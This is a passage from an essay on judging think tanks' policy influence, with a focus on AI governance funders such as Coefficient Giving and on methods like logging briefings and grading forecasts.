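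Open Philanthropy mostly listed as sources the Center's own web pages and exchanges with Todd Moss, who had led the Nigerian work there before he founded the Hub. It listed no interviews with the officials who made the decisions. Still, the review includes its assumptions, so an outsider can recalculate the result. In it, Open Philanthropy also wrote that the grant would most likely bring little or no humanitarian benefit, but that a small chance of a very large benefit justified it.

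Its public record on AI policy is thinner. In April 2025 it recommended $11.5 million over two years for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* describes the institute in a few sentences and names no decision that the money should affect. Staff may have written much more in private, including forecasts.

In the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) of Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025), Alexander Berger admits that he struggled for years to explain the organisation's track record clearly. His list of its biggest wins names two housing reforms, in New York and California, that its grantees helped to achieve. On AI, he says that it "jumpstarted the field" of safety and security, but he names no government decision. This is probably a fair description, because much of the early money went on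 training and new research centres. The year before, he had been open about setbacks, reporting less political appetite for AI safety and citing Newsom's veto.

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving hired Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, to run its grants on American AI policy. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) praises the think tank's "incredible track record of counterfactual policy impact" but offers no evidence for it. Coefficient Giving had funded the think tank early on, so it was also praising its own funding decision.

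### Usefulness instead of influence

Some specialists would stop asking whether think tanks have influence. *Not influential but useful* (On Think Tanks, 2024) argues for this by citing cases in which think tanks failed to sway governments. British think tanks from across the political spectrum argued against Brexit, and all of Britain's development think tanks opposed merging the aid ministry into the Foreign Office. Peru kept its schools closed for two years during the pandemic, although former directors of two leading think tanks ran the education ministry for most of that time.

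On Think Tanks proposes asking whether officials, journalists, funders and others find a think tank useful, for example as a source of evidence, a place to meet or a training ground. Guy Lodge, then at the Institute for Public Policy Research in London, took it as a warning sign if funders too often turned down new ideas, if the government did not call for a briefing every week or two, or if the progressive press ignored the institute's work.

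These signs take almost no effort to track, and they are hard to inflate because they depend on what other people do. They also suit research that gradually changes how officials think, an effect that a search for decisions will miss. The Hewlett Foundation similarly would like think tanks to explain which opportunities they are preparing for, who asks them questions and where their ideas get stuck.

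But the list of defeats is as selective as an annual report's list of wins. Most are prominent decisions in which politicians had a lot at stake, so they are weak evidence about influence on narrow technical rules. The list also includes the Iraq war, but scholars at the American Enterprise Institute had argued for the invasion, so it may be an example of think tank influence.

How useful a think tank is also depends on who is judging. On Think Tanks counts a think tank as useful when it lends credibility to a politician's proposal, takes the blame for a bad idea, or lets a bank's chief executive run into the finance minister at an event. An AI company might find a think tank extremely useful for delaying a rule. A foundation that wants safer AI funds a think tank to bring about different government decisions, and a think tank could be popular with everybody without ever doing that.

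An AI governance body should therefore track signs like Lodge's every few months as an early warning, because an organisation that nobody calls is unlikely to be changing much. Usefulness is a fair main test for a body like GovAI, which promises to help decision-makers, provided the body also asks officials who stopped calling how useful it was. Any organisation that tells funders it changed a decision still needs evidence that it did.

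### What is different about AI

AI policy can change within weeks. In June 2025, while the US Senate was considering a moratorium on state AI laws, LawAI advised on broadband grants, Senate procedure and the lawsuits that states might face. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. No single memo can have decided such a lopsided vote, though good advice may have affected which senators acted first. An evaluator would need notes from those weeks to find out, which is the main reason to log briefings on the day they happen.

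Fast decisions give an organisation quicker feedback, but governments can reverse them just as fast. A review that stops at the end of the year will miss many reversals, so the organisation should return to its old claims each December and update its estimate of how likely each rule is to last.

Much of the expertise in AI is in the companies that governments want to regulate. LawAI compares the reported offer of €190 million to one researcher at Meta with the budget of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is about $10 million a year. Officials therefore have fewer people to ask than they would in an older field, so an outside group may have more influence, and its mistakes are more likely to go uncorrected. Some of what the group tells officials will have come from the companies, so the log should record the source of each important fact.

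An organisation's log of its work needs separate entries for advice to AI companies. GovAI's researchers, for example, give feedback on companies' safety frameworks. These frameworks are not government decisions, but California's SB 53 now requires them, so someone who improved a company's framework may have affected the law indirectly. A log limited to meetings with officials would miss this.

The hardest problem is the lack of time. Open Philanthropy thought three years was too short to reassess a mature think tank, but its successor, Coefficient Giving, is now planning for the possibility that AI transforms the world within a few years. It expects to commit over $1 billion this year to technical safety, security and building up the field, compared with $168 million in 2024, according to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). A typical grant now needs approval from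 one person besides its investigator, and Coefficient Giving approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation.

Progress that fast leaves less time to investigate, but an organisation can still write down a forecast in an hour. Short timelines also change the value of a rule-year. If the most dangerous year is equally likely to be any of the next five, bringing a rule forward by one year has a one in five chance of covering it. If it could be any of the next 20, the chance is one in 20. A funder that expects rapid progress should therefore put more weight on speed and less on enlightenment, the slow influence of research on how officials think. It should also accept that it may never learn which of its grants worked.

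### Visible wins and the cost of claiming them

Funders who reward visible wins encourage grantees to choose safe projects, just as scorecards do. In the invented portfolio, officials already wanted project C's rule, yet project C counted as much on the scorecard as project A.

Counting publications is most misleading for work done out of public view. Moss describes how several organisations worked for years to end the World Bank's ban on nuclear projects. They published no reports on it and held no public events, so a funder who counted publications would have ended the grant. The *New York Times* covered the change only after it had happened.

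Claiming credit for a policy can also put it at risk. Officials defend a policy more readily when they think of it as their own, as RAND's analysts found with the Air Force. Claiming credit also gives opponents something to attack, and the Senate inquiry into RAND quoted its chief executive's remark about helping to draft Biden's order. Allies may resent the claim and share less next time.

Keeping quiet also has drawbacks, as the criticism of AI policy fellowships showed. An organisation can promptly publish which offices it briefed, what it proposed and who paid. It can share its estimates of the effect privately with its board and funders, then publish the graded claims two years later, including those it graded as unlikely. Someone outside the organisation should hold a copy of the January forecasts so that nobody can change them afterwards without being noticed.
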